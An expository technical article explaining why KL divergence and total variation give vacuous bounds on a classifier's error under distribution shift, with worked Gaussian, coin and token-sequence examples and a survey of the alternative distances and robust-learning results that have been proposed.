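# Why KL divergence and total variation give vacuous bounds on out-of-distribution error, and what has been proposed instead

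## Bounds under distribution shift and when they are vacuous

Distribution shift occurs when a machine learning model is used on data that follow a different probability distribution from its training data. Models often lose accuracy under such a shift. Learning theorists try to bound the error on the new data in advance by the error on the old data plus a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. Total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence are the textbook measures, but they usually give a bound above 100%, which is vacuous because the error rate can never exceed 100%. Researchers have been proposing other distances since about 2006.

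Testing a model on data from its training distribution does not replace a guarantee, because the model can do much worse on new data that differs from that distribution. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) describes a neural network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. Two rules fit those photographs perfectly: "cat or dog", and "cat or dog, but swap the answer if the top-left pixel is yellow". On photographs where that pixel is yellow, the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. Nobody seriously expects a real network to fail this way, but the classical theorems cannot rule it out because they assume a single distribution for training and testing.

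*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the same worry about more consequential systems. It says that infinitely many functions can match the training data while diverging elsewhere, and that a model may do well on its training loss yet act unsafely once the inputs shift. The agenda is particularly concerned with high-stakes uses, where a single error could cause large-scale harm and the shift from training to deployment is a likely source of errors. A bound on average error would not settle that concern, since an error rate of 0.1% still leaves room for one disastrous action, and even the average is hard to bound.

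### Source, target and the general form of the bound

The source distribution, S, is the one the training inputs come from. The target distribution, T, is the one the model faces in testing or use. Let f_S and f_T be the correct labelling rules in the two places, and h the classifier. Under 0-1 loss a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0, so the average loss is simply the probability of a wrong answer:

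source error = probability that h(x) ≠ f_S(x), for x from S

target error = probability that h(x) ≠ f_T(x), for x from T

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that learns from one group of users and then serves a new user who receives a different mix of email. If everyone agrees on what counts as spam, this is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the rule from input to label does not. If the new user also likes the airline promotions that the first group reported as junk, the rule has changed too, which is a concept shift.

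Their first theorem has the form that nearly all later work keeps:

target error ≤ source error + distance between S and T + label-change term

The label-change term is the average disagreement between f_S and f_T over inputs from S or from T, whichever is smaller. It is zero under pure covariate shift. In their lecture slides *Generic Analysis of Domain Adaptation by Divergence Notions*, Feng and Tian (2024) call the distance "covariate shift" and the label-change term "posterior drift", another name for concept shift. Ben-David and colleagues use twice the total variation as the distance, while Feng and Tian show that the total variation itself is enough.

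*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out a defect in the last term. Source data determine f_S only on inputs that S can produce. If every source photograph has a red pixel, the source rule's label for a photograph with a yellow pixel instead is undefined, and the disagreement there can take any value. Choosing the smaller of the two averages helps when one distribution covers everything the other can produce, but both averages are undefined when each produces inputs that the other never does.

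Labelled source data and unlabelled target data cannot determine a classifier's target error, however much of each is available. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) gives a short proof that two different target labelling rules can fit everything observed and still give the same classifier different errors. It concludes that one has to restrict the kind of shift first. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, likewise call bounding error under shift fundamentally impossible without assumptions. In the bound above, the assumption concerns the label-change term. Ben-David and colleagues expect that term to be small in practice and focus on the distance, which causes the problems with total variation and KL.

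### Two senses of "vacuous"

An upper bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is 1 or more, because it holds for every classifier, even one that is always wrong.

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, works through a case with no shift in it at all. Take a small two-class neural network with 100 hidden units, whose weights can only be +1 or −1, reading greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels. There are 2^1,000,100 such networks. Suppose one of them classifies 10,000 training images perfectly. A standard bound that covers all the networks at once, with 95% confidence, limits the error on fresh images to

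√( ln(2^1,000,100 / 0.05) / (2 × 10,000) )

Alquier prints the result as 13.58, but the arithmetic gives about 5.9. The bound is vacuous either way, because the fraction of images the network misclassifies cannot exceed 1.

With a million training images, the same formula gives about 0.59. Alquier counts that bound as vacuous too, and there is a good case for doing so, because a coin flip is wrong only half the time. In this weaker sense, a bound is vacuous if it is no better than guessing, which puts the threshold at 0.5 for two equally common classes and 0.9 for ten. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) instead puts the threshold at 1, and *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) calls bounds just below 1 "nearly vacuous". It is therefore worth checking which threshold a "non-vacuous" bound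 meets, since a bound of 0.8 on a two-class problem is below 1 but still useless.

Rosenfeld and Garg describe the older bounds for shifted data as "typically vacuous in practice".

### Total variation, KL and the families they belong to

The total variation distance (TV) between S and T is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 under S and 0.6 under T, TV is 0.1, because the probability of heads differs by 0.1 and no other event's probability differs by more. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when some event is certain under one and impossible under the other.

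KL divergence is an average of log ratios. At each outcome, divide the target probability by the source probability, take the natural logarithm, and average over draws from T. For the same coin:

KL(T||S) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The order of the arguments matters, sometimes enormously. Let S be a coin that always lands heads and T one that lands tails 1% of the time. TV is a mere 0.01, and KL(S||T) is about 0.01 as well. But KL(T||S) is infinite, because T puts some probability where S has none. For a deployed model that is an ordinary situation: it only takes a few inputs of a kind that the training distribution could never produce.

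KL belongs to the family of f-divergences, which depend only on the density ratio r(x), the target density divided by the source density at x. Each member has the form

D(T||S) = average over S of φ(r(x))

for some convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. Choosing φ(r) = r ln r gives KL, (r − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, (√r − 1)² gives the Hellinger distance in its squared form, and ½|r − 1| gives TV. In the first coin example the ratios are 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, so chi-squared comes to 0.04 and the TV formula returns 0.1, as it should. Nothing in the definition refers to which inputs resemble each other. If T consists of the source photographs with one pixel changed to a colour that S never produces, KL(T||S) is infinite, exactly as it would be if T consisted of pure noise that S never produces.

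Integral probability metrics (IPMs) start from a class F of functions on the inputs:

IPM(S, T) = largest value of |average of f over T − average of f over S|, for f in F

The distance depends on the choice of F, and removing functions from F never increases it. If F contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, the distance is TV again. If F contains only functions that change slowly as the input changes, it is the Wasserstein distance, which is small when T is a slightly shifted copy of S.

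TV is thus both a φ-divergence and an IPM, and Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) proved in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that it is the only non-trivial distance that is both. (Their TV ranges over functions between −1 and 1, so it is twice the TV here.) Anyone who finds TV too large can either stay with density ratios and change φ, or keep the form of the IPM and remove functions from F.

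### The other KL, between models

A search for KL divergence in generalization bounds will mostly turn up PAC-Bayes theory, the subject of Alquier's introduction. This theory studies learners that pick a model at random from a probability distribution over models. The learner fixes one such distribution, the prior, before seeing any data, and chooses another, the posterior, afterwards. The KL in these bounds measures how far training has moved the learner from the prior to the posterior, not how far the test inputs have shifted from the training inputs. In Alquier's example, a uniform prior over the 2^1,000,100 networks and a posterior that picks a single one give a KL of about 693,000 nats, the logarithm of the number of networks. The bound was so bad because this KL is so large.

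The two quantities appear side by side in a bound that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use to think about fine-tuning language models. With n training examples, losses between 0 and C, and a failure probability δ, they have

expected test loss ≤ training loss + C √( (KL(posterior||prior) + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln n + 8) / (2n − 1) ) + C × TV(test data, training data)

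They note that one can replace the TV at the end with an expression in KL(test data||training data). The bound then contains two KL divergences, one between posterior and prior and one between test and training data, and more training data shrinks only the term containing the first. For example, with C = 1, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 1,000 nats between posterior and prior, the middle term is about 0.23 at 10,000 examples and about 0.023 at a million. If the TV between test and training data is 0.3, it stays at 0.3 however many examples one collects from the same training distribution.

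Liu and colleagues suggest that this fixed term explains a pattern in their experiments. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math models on mathematics problems from a single band of difficulty, accuracy rose with the amount of data and then levelled off, sooner for easy problems than for hard ones. They call their use of the bound interpretive, and their argument depends only on the last term not shrinking.

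Total variation, like KL, can compare either distributions over models or distributions over data. *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Amit, Moran and colleagues, 2022) replaces the KL between the posterior and prior over models with TV or the Wasserstein distance. From here on, KL and TV mean distances between data distributions.

### The shifted Gaussian example

The distances are easier to compare in an example where we can calculate everything. Suppose each input has d coordinates, which under S are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. T differs only in that every coordinate has mean 0.1. Under both distributions, the correct label is 1 when the first coordinate exceeds −0.126 and 0 otherwise, so this is a pure covariate shift and the label-change term is zero. The classifier has learned a slightly wrong threshold and outputs 1 when the first coordinate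 exceeds 0.

It makes a mistake exactly when the first coordinate falls between −0.126 and 0. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution function:

source error = Φ(0) − Φ(−0.126) = 0.5000 − 0.4499 ≈ 0.050

Under T the same strip lies between 0.226 and 0.1 below the new mean, which gives

target error = Φ(−0.1) − Φ(−0.226) = 0.4602 − 0.4106 ≈ 0.050

To two decimal places, the errors are 5.01% and 4.96%, so the shift lowers the error by about 0.05 percentage points. The other d − 1 coordinates don't affect the calculation, so the result is the same for every d.

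The distributions move apart as d grows. The distance between their centres is 0.1 × √d, which is 0.1 in one dimension and 10 in ten thousand dimensions. Apart from a shift of 0.1 in one direction, this movement is in directions that neither the classifier nor the label uses. Aaronson and colleagues prove more general guarantees for classifiers that depend on few features. These guarantees require the two distributions to match, at least approximately, on the features that the classifier and the true rule rely on, and they can hold even when the TV between the full distributions is 1.

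A good distance should therefore be close to zero here, whatever the dimension. With a source error of 0.05, the bound is no better than a coin flip once the distance reaches 0.45, and it becomes vacuous in the strict sense at 0.95.

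## How total variation and KL bound the test error

The general bound is the source error plus a distance between S and T. When the distance is total variation, the proof takes a few lines.

Suppose first that both distributions share one labelling rule f. Call the set of inputs on which the classifier h disagrees with f its error region, E. In the shifted Gaussian example, E is the strip where the first coordinate lies between −0.126 and 0. The source error is the probability of E under S, and the target error is the probability of the same set under T, so

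target error − source error = T(E) − S(E)

TV is the largest such difference for any set at all, so

target error ≤ source error + TV(S, T)

If the labelling rules differ, the proof needs one more step. Wherever h disagrees with f_T, either h disagrees with f_S or the two rules disagree with each other. Under S, then, h disagrees with f_T with probability at most the source error plus S(f_S ≠ f_T), the probability that the rules disagree. Moving from S to T adds at most TV. One can also move to T first and compare the rules there. The smaller of the two disagreements is the label-change term:

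target error ≤ source error + TV(S, T) + label-change term

This is Theorem 1 of Ben-David and colleagues without their factor of 2 on TV. That factor enters in the last line of their proof, which adds up the absolute difference between the two densities over all inputs. Half of that total comes from inputs more common under T and half from inputs less common under T, and only the first half can raise the error. With the factor of 2, the bound is vacuous once TV reaches 0.5.

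In the shifted Gaussian example with a single coordinate, the bound is reasonable. Two normal distributions with variance 1 and means Δ apart have a TV of 2Φ(Δ/2) − 1, which is 0.040 for Δ = 0.1. The bound on the target error is therefore 9.0%, while the true value is 4.96%. The bound gets looser with every added coordinate because TV grows with the dimension.

Ben-David and colleagues have two objections to their own theorem. First, nobody can estimate TV accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Second, they object to the step from E to "any set at all". TV is a supremum over all measurable sets, which include practically any collection of inputs, while a classifier from a limited class can only err on sets of certain shapes. If the classifier and the true rule are both linear, for example, the error region lies between two flat boundaries, but the supremum also includes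 sets such as all photographs with a yellow top-left pixel.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, prove the corresponding bound for any loss with a maximum M. The source and target losses differ by at most M times the l1 distance, which is again twice TV. They add that the bound is generally uninformative, since this distance can be large even when the situation favours adaptation. They also point out that only the region where h and f differ affects the error, but f is unknown on the target, so we can't directly calculate how probable that region is.

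### From TV to KL

KL is often easier to work with than TV, partly because it adds up over independent coordinates. The usual way to get a KL bound on the error is to bound TV by KL and substitute. The best-known inequality for this is Pinsker's:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof that also shows where the inequality loses precision. It starts with two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. Their KL divergence is

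kl(p||q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

with a small "kl" to mark the two-outcome case. As q moves away from p, this quantity grows at the rate |q − p| / (q(1 − q)). Since q(1 − q) is never more than 1/4, the rate is at least 4|q − p|, and adding it up along the way from p to q gives kl(p||q) ≥ 2(p − q)². For general distributions, pick any event and treat its probabilities under T and S as the two coins. Their kl is at most KL(T||S), for a reason that comes up again below. Applying this to the event with the largest difference in probability gives Pinsker's inequality.

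The error bound is then source error + √(KL/2), which reaches 1 at a KL of 2 nats even if the source error is zero. Canonne calls Pinsker's inequality "totally and utterly useless" beyond that point. Two distributions with finite KL must overlap, so their TV is below 1, but Pinsker's inequality can't establish this when the KL is 2 nats or more.

The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, from 1978, does better at large KL:

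TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL))

The proof compares the source and target probabilities at each outcome. Over all outcomes, the smaller probabilities sum to 1 − TV and the larger ones sum to 1 + TV. At each outcome, the smaller times the larger is the product of the source and target probabilities. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that (1 + TV)(1 − TV) is at least the square of the sum of √(source probability × target probability), and Jensen's inequality shows that this square is at least e^(−KL). Therefore 1 − TV² ≥ e^(−KL), which rearranges to TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−KL)).

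Canonne describes the Bretagnolle–Huber bound as never vacuous. This is true for TV, but the bound on test error also adds the source error, so it can still reach 1. With a source error of 5%, it does so at a KL of 2.3 nats. Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter than Pinsker only above about 1.6 nats, where both inequalities allow a TV of 0.89. On a two-class problem, the bound on test error reaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing, at a much smaller KL.

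The inequality is more useful for Canonne's motivating problem of finding how many tosses it takes to tell a biased coin from a fair one with a very small chance of a mistake. The difference between a TV of 0.99 and 0.9999 matters in that problem, but both values are too large to give a useful bound on a classifier's error rate.

Sharper inequalities between KL and TV help only a little. At a KL of 2 nats, one that Canonne credits to Vajda limits TV to about 0.90, compared with 0.93 from Bretagnolle–Huber and 1 from Pinsker. A looser version of Bretagnolle–Huber in Tsybakov's textbook, 1 − ½e^(−KL), allows a TV of 0.5 even when the two distributions are identical.

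### Applying KL to the errors directly

All of these bounds use total variation and then add the source error. It is better to apply KL directly to the source and test errors.

Suppose someone draws an input and reveals only whether the classifier gets it wrong. Under S, the answer is "wrong" with probability equal to the source error, and under T with probability equal to the target error. These are two coins again. The data-processing inequality states that passing two distributions through the same function never increases the KL between them. KL(T||S) measures how strongly, on average, a draw from T counts as evidence for T over S, and someone who learns only "right" or "wrong" has less evidence than someone who sees the whole input. Therefore

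kl(target error || source error) ≤ KL(T||S)

We can prove this case by splitting KL(T||S), an average of log ratios over draws from T, into a part inside E and a part outside. Inside E, the average log ratio is at least ln(T(E)/S(E)) by Jensen's inequality. The same bound holds outside E, with the probabilities of E replaced by those of its complement. Weighting the two bounds by their probabilities under T and adding them gives the left-hand side.

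No formula solves this for the target error, but a computer can find the largest value that satisfies it by a few steps of trial and error. Using kl directly is never worse than relaxing it with Pinsker's inequality, and it is much better at small error rates. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, makes the same point about a bound from ordinary generalization theory, where kl compares training error with true error. Pinsker's inequality is loose at small error rates because its proof replaces q(1 − q) with 1/4. At an error rate of 5%, q(1 − q) is 0.0475, about a fifth of that.

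The largest conceivable target error is 1, and kl(1||source error) is ln(1/source error). The bound therefore becomes vacuous when

KL(T||S) = ln(1 / source error)

which is 3.0 nats for a source error of 5% and 4.6 nats for 1%. The table gives the KL, in nats, at which each bound stops being useful on a problem with two equally common classes.

| Bound | 5% source error: reaches 0.5 | 5% source error: reaches 1 | 1% source error: reaches 0.5 | 1% source error: reaches 1 |
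|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 0.41 | 1.8 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber | 0.23 | 2.3 | 0.27 | 3.9 |
| Data processing | 0.83 | 3.0 | 1.61 | 4.6 |

Lowering a classifier's source error tightens the data-processing bound a lot but hardly tightens Pinsker's. If the source error is exactly zero, kl(target error||0) is infinite for any positive target error, so a finite KL(T||S) forces the target error to be zero too, whereas Pinsker's bound at 2 nats still allows an error of 100%. This result has limited practical use because no finite test set can show that an error rate is exactly zero, and KL(T||S) is finite only if everything with zero probability under S also has zero probability under T.

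In the one-coordinate Gaussian example, KL is Δ²/2, or 0.005 nats. Bretagnolle–Huber then bounds the target error by 12.1%, Pinsker by 10.0% and data processing by 7.3%. The data-processing bound is lower than the 9.0% from the exact TV because KL increases sharply when a small probability is multiplied. Raising the probability of E from 5% to 9% would require a KL of at least 0.014 nats, almost three times the actual value.

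Swapping S and T in the argument gives a second bound, kl(source error||target error) ≤ KL(S||T). This bound keeps the target error below 1 whenever KL(S||T) is finite and the source error is below 1, because T must then give some probability to the inputs that the classifier gets right. But when KL(S||T) is 3 nats and the source error is 5%, it still allows a target error of 97%.

### A target made of the classifier's mistakes

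No proof that uses only the source error and the distance can improve on the TV bound or the data-processing bound, because for each bound there is a target distribution on which the error equals the bound.

Let T be S conditioned on the classifier's mistakes. In the spam example, this is a user who receives only the emails that the filter gets wrong, in the same proportions as before. Labels have not changed, so this is a pure covariate shift, and the target error is 100%. The density ratio is 1/(source error) everywhere in E and zero elsewhere, so

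KL(T||S) = ln(1 / source error)

TV(S, T) = 1 − source error

With a source error of 5%, these come to 3.0 nats and 0.95. Both bounds give exactly 1, and they are right.

The same construction works for milder shifts. The target raises the total probability of E from the source error s to any larger value t, up to 1, lowers the probability of everything else to 1 − t, and keeps the proportions within each part the same. The TV between this target and S is t − s and the KL is kl(t||s), so both bounds hold with equality.

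The bounds are therefore loose because they must hold for every target distribution at a given distance, including one that moves probability onto the inputs the classifier gets wrong. In the one-coordinate Gaussian example, the worst target at 0.005 nats raises the probability of the strip from 5% to 7.3%. The actual target, also at 0.005 nats, shifts the whole Gaussian by 0.1 and barely changes the strip's probability.

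Sometimes it is right to guard against a test distribution concentrated on the model's mistakes. A spammer who notices which messages get through and sends more of those produces something very like S conditioned on the filter's mistakes. But a hospital that buys a new scanner doesn't choose its images by whether a model will misread them, so the bound is needlessly pessimistic in that case.

Statisticians also use these worst cases to design prediction methods when they expect only a small shift. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) studies prediction sets, which are lists of labels meant to contain the true one with, say, 95% probability. It enlarges the sets so that the 95% holds for every test distribution within a chosen f-divergence of the training distribution. Inverting the kl formula shows that, to keep the miss rate at or below 5% under any shift of up to 0.1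 nats, the sets must miss at most about 0.27% of the time on the source.

For TV, *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the worst-case coverage as the source coverage minus the allowed TV, or zero if that is negative. A 95% guarantee against a TV of 0.04 therefore requires 99% coverage on the source, and against a TV of 0.06 even perfect source coverage guarantees only 94%. The bound also requires choosing how large a shift to allow for. Cauchois and colleagues propose methods for estimating a plausible size, but they call these methods heuristic.

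### Equal source errors get equal bounds

The targets within a given KL divergence of S form a KL ball around S. A classifier's worst error in this ball is the largest t for which kl(t||s) is at most the radius. For a TV ball, the worst error is s plus the radius, capped at 1. The drawback is that both values depend on the classifier only through its source error s.

Cauchois and colleagues prove the corresponding result for prediction sets and a broad family of f-divergences. The correction depends on the divergence, the radius and the desired coverage, but not on the data distribution. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) gives a formula for the Hellinger distance, which again depends on the classifier only through its source error. With the squared distance scaled to run from 0 to 1, the formula reaches an error of 1 at 1 − √s, the squared distance between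 S and S conditioned on the mistakes. For the one-coordinate Gaussian example it gives 7.4%, compared with 7.3% from KL. Reducing the comparison to two outcomes is a standard technique. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) uses it to prove refined versions of Pinsker's and Bretagnolle–Huber's inequalities, and credits the general observation to Harremoës and Vajda.

TV and KL can give the same bound for two classifiers with very different target errors. In the cats-and-dogs example, suppose 1% of source photographs have a yellow top-left pixel, 50% of target photographs do, and nothing else changes. One classifier is wrong on a random 1% of photographs, regardless of the pixel, and the other is wrong exactly when the pixel is yellow. Both have a source error of 1%. The shift has a KL of 1.61 nats and a TV of 0.49, and either distance bounds the target error of both classifiers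 at 50%. The actual target error is 1% for the first classifier and 50% for the second.

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for f-divergence balls and 0-1 loss, training against the worst case does not produce more robust classifiers. In the method it analyses, an adversary reweights the training examples, within a fixed f-divergence, to make the average loss as large as possible, and the learner looks for the classifier with the lowest such worst-case loss. The paper's first theorem states that, of two classifiers, the one with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, and vice versa, as long as the worst-case error is below 1. The best classifier against the adversary is therefore the best classifier on the source.

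Real training uses a smooth stand-in for the 0-1 loss, and with that loss adversarial training does change what the learner does. Hu and colleagues prove that it amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the learner more sensitive to outliers. They trained linear models on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5 nats. Adversarial training gave a higher ordinary test error than plain training on all eight, though by only 0.1 percentage points on one of them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error was 11.5% with adversarial training and 10.0% with plain training. By the kl formula, these correspond to worst-case errors of about 52% and 50%, so adversarial training also slightly raised the worst-case error.

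In the PhD thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) argues that assuming the test distribution is close to the training distribution in an f-divergence "brings nothing to the table" for classification, because no algorithm can use the assumption to beat ordinary training. Arjovsky's explanation is that the assumption allows too many test distributions. They include every reweighting of the examples up to a certain size, so the learner has to treat every example as equally important, which ordinary training already does.

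Arjovsky leaves out the condition that the worst-case error be below 1, which matters when shifts are large. At a KL divergence of 5 nats or more, classifiers with source errors of 1% and 5% both have a worst-case error of 1, so the worst case can't be used to rank them.

The theorem is specific to 0-1 loss. In regression, where training and testing use the same continuous loss, Hu and colleagues allow that the method may give genuine robustness, though with sensitivity to outliers. For 0-1 loss, the bounds are still valid but useless for choosing a model, because picking the classifier with the smallest bound is the same as picking the one with the smallest source error.

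Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately. They propose sorting the data into groups and letting the adversary change only how common each group is. The worst case then depends on how evenly a classifier's errors are spread across the groups. If the groups are "red pixel" and "yellow pixel", the first classifier above has a worst-case error of 1% and the second has 50%, as one would want. On a dataset of letters, with the classes as groups, training against this weaker adversary cut the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5%, while ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. However, someone has to choose the right groups in advance, and a grouping that ignores the pixel would miss the problem.

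### Other divergences

Since KL can be infinite when TV is tiny, one might try a gentler f-divergence. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, derive bounds for many f-divergences at once, and for IPMs. They picture the change between the training and test distributions as reshaping a pile of earth in two stages. The first stage gives the pile an intermediate shape and contributes a term that depends on an f-divergence. With divergences such as KL, this stage can't put earth where there was none. The second stage completes the change and contributes a term given by an IPM, and it can put earth anywhere. The bound is the smallest sum of the two terms over all intermediate shapes. It becomes a pure f-divergence bound if the first stage makes the whole change, and a pure IPM bound, such as one with TV or the Wasserstein distance,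 if the second stage does.

Their framework covers the learning algorithm as well as the shift, so the bounds also contain a term for how much the trained model depends on each training example. Without that term, and for losses between 0 and 1, the gap between target and source loss is at most

- TV
- √(KL/2), with KL in either direction
- √H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance on a scale from 0 to 2
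- √(2 JS), where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL from S and from T to their equal mixture

In one of their examples, a learner estimates how often a coin lands heads from ten tosses, and its loss is the squared difference between its estimate and each new toss. The training coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the test coin's probability shrinks towards zero. When it is small enough, the KL bound exceeds 1, while the Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and TV bounds do not. The shift's contribution to the KL bound exceeds 1 when the test coin's probability of heads falls below about 0.012, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The shift's contribution to the other bounds approaches 0.86 for Hellinger, 0.74 for Jensen–Shannon and 0.60 for TV.

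The plotted KL bound fails partly because it uses KL(S||T), which becomes very large when heads is common in training and almost impossible in testing. The reverse divergence, KL(T||S), stays below 0.92 nats, so Pinsker's inequality would bound total variation by 0.68. If the test distribution contains new kinds of input, KL(T||S) is infinite instead.

The Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon bounds can also be vacuous. For two distributions with no overlap, they are 1.41 and 1.18. How the f-divergence bounds compare with one another depends on the shift. When the training coin lands heads with probability 0.3 and the test coin with probability 0.1, the Hellinger and Jensen–Shannon bounds are tighter than the KL bound. When the test probability is 0.5, only the chi-squared bound is. None of these bounds can be tighter than the TV bound, because each is an upper bound on TV, as Pinsker's is.

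The 7.3% in the Gaussian example is consistent with this. It is lower than the TV figure because the data-processing bound uses the source error inside the divergence, whereas the bounds in the list hold for any source error and don't use its actual value. Every f-divergence still gives the same bound for two classifiers with the same source error. To separate them, a distance must use information that density ratios leave out, such as where the classifiers can disagree with the true rule.

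## Why real training and test distributions lie so far apart

For a classifier with a source error of 5%, the data-processing bound becomes vacuous at a KL of 3 nats and the TV bound at a TV of 0.95. Real shifts often exceed both limits, even when the training and test data look alike and the classifier does equally well on both. This is mainly because a photograph or a page of text has thousands of parts, and KL and TV are sensitive to small differences in every part, whether or not those differences affect the label.

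### Many small differences

When the coordinates of an input are independent under both distributions, each density is the product of its coordinate densities. The log density ratio is then a sum with one term per coordinate, so the KL between the full distributions is the sum of the KLs between the coordinate distributions.

In the shifted Gaussian example, the log ratio for a single coordinate x is 0.1x − 0.005. Under T, x averages 0.1, which gives a KL of 0.01 − 0.005 = 0.005 nats. For d coordinates,

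KL(T||S) = 0.005 d

TV can't add up like this because it never exceeds 1, but we can still calculate it. The event that best separates the two distributions is "the average of all the coordinates is above 0.05", which is halfway between the two means. An average of d independent coordinates has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so this event has probability Φ(0.05√d) under T and 1 − Φ(0.05√d) under S. TV is the difference:

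TV(S, T) = 2Φ(0.05√d) − 1

A shift of 0.1 is hard to detect in one coordinate, which varies by about 1 from draw to draw. The average of 1,000 coordinates varies by only about 0.03, so the same shift is easy to detect there. The last row of the table is for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers.

| Coordinates | KL (nats) | TV | TV bound on target error | Data-processing bound | Actual target error |
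|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 9% | 7% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 43% | 38% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.89 | 94% | 100% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.9999994 | 105% | 100% | 5% |
| 150,528 | 753 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻⁸⁴ | 105% | 100% | 5% |

The next table gives the approximate number of coordinates at which each bound stops being useful.

| Bound | Reaches 50% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 81 | 361 |
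| Bretagnolle–Huber | 45 | 466 |
| Data processing | 166 | 600 |
| Exact TV | 143 | 1,537 |

These inputs are tiny by machine learning standards. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. Even if every coordinate moves by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the KL for the 224 by 224 image is still 7.5 nats and the TV is 0.95.

A sharper inequality could not make the bound useful, even for someone who knew both distributions exactly. A different classifier on 1,000 coordinates, which is wrong whenever their average exceeds 0.052, has a source error of 5% and a target error of 94%. Any bound that holds for every classifier with a 5% source error must therefore allow a target error of at least 94%.

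The growth of TV doesn't depend on the Gaussian shape either. At each outcome, the smaller of the source and target probabilities is at most the square root of their product. The smaller probabilities sum to 1 − TV, so 1 − TV is at most the sum of these square roots. If the coordinates are independent, that sum is a product with one factor per coordinate, and each factor is below 1 if the coordinate's distribution has changed at all. When the same small change occurs in every coordinate, 1 − TV shrinks at least exponentially with the number of coordinates. In the Gaussian example, each factor is e^(−0.00125).

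Oddly, this means that better measurements make the bounds worse. Doubling the height and width of the image in the example quadruples the KL, to about 3,011 nats, while the classifier's error stays the same.

### Text and other sequences

The parts of real inputs are rarely independent. For dependent parts, KL follows the chain rule, which takes them in order and compares the distributions of each part given everything before it. In text the parts are tokens, the words or word fragments that language models read and write. The rule is

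KL(T||S) = average over texts from T of the sum, over positions, of KL(T(next token | text so far) || S(next token | text so far))

No term in the sum is negative, so a longer text can never bring the two distributions closer together.

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to flag faulty answers from one language model and then uses it on answers from an updated version. The prompts are the same, but the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions averages 0.03 nats, about the same as between a coin that lands heads 62% of the time and a fair one. Over 500 tokens, this adds up to 15 nats. The data-processing bound becomes vacuous after about 100 tokens for a classifier with a 5% source error, and after about 150 for one with a 1% source error. At 500 tokens, it is vacuous unless the source error is below about one in 3 million.

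A large KL does not imply a large TV, but TV is also large when small differences are spread over many tokens. If the tokens are independent and each contributes 0.03 nats of KL, the square-root argument gives a TV of about 0.98 or higher after 500 tokens.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, encountered this problem while trying to evaluate new language models cheaply. One method reuses answers that an older model has already given, weighting each by its density ratio, with the new model as the target and the old one as the source. This works only if the old model sometimes gives answers typical of the new one. They call the probability that it does so "coverage" and state that, for independent tokens, it falls exponentially with the length of the answer times the KL per token. Their proof is only a sketch based on large-deviation theory, but they also ran a simulation.

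The simulated texts had 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, with a few very common tokens and many rare ones, as in real language. The new model gave higher-reward tokens more probability, with a small, medium or large shift. For the medium and large shifts, coverage dropped from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400, and the error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. Estimates from fresh answers sampled from the new model had an error of about 0.01 at every length. The weights in the simulation were exact, so errors in estimating probabilities could not have caused the weighted estimate's growing error.

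The simulated outcome depended only on the first token, plus noise, much as only the first coordinate matters in the shifted Gaussian example. Weighting by the first token alone would have worked however long the text was. The density ratio of the whole text also includes a factor for every later token, and these factors add only noise to the weights.

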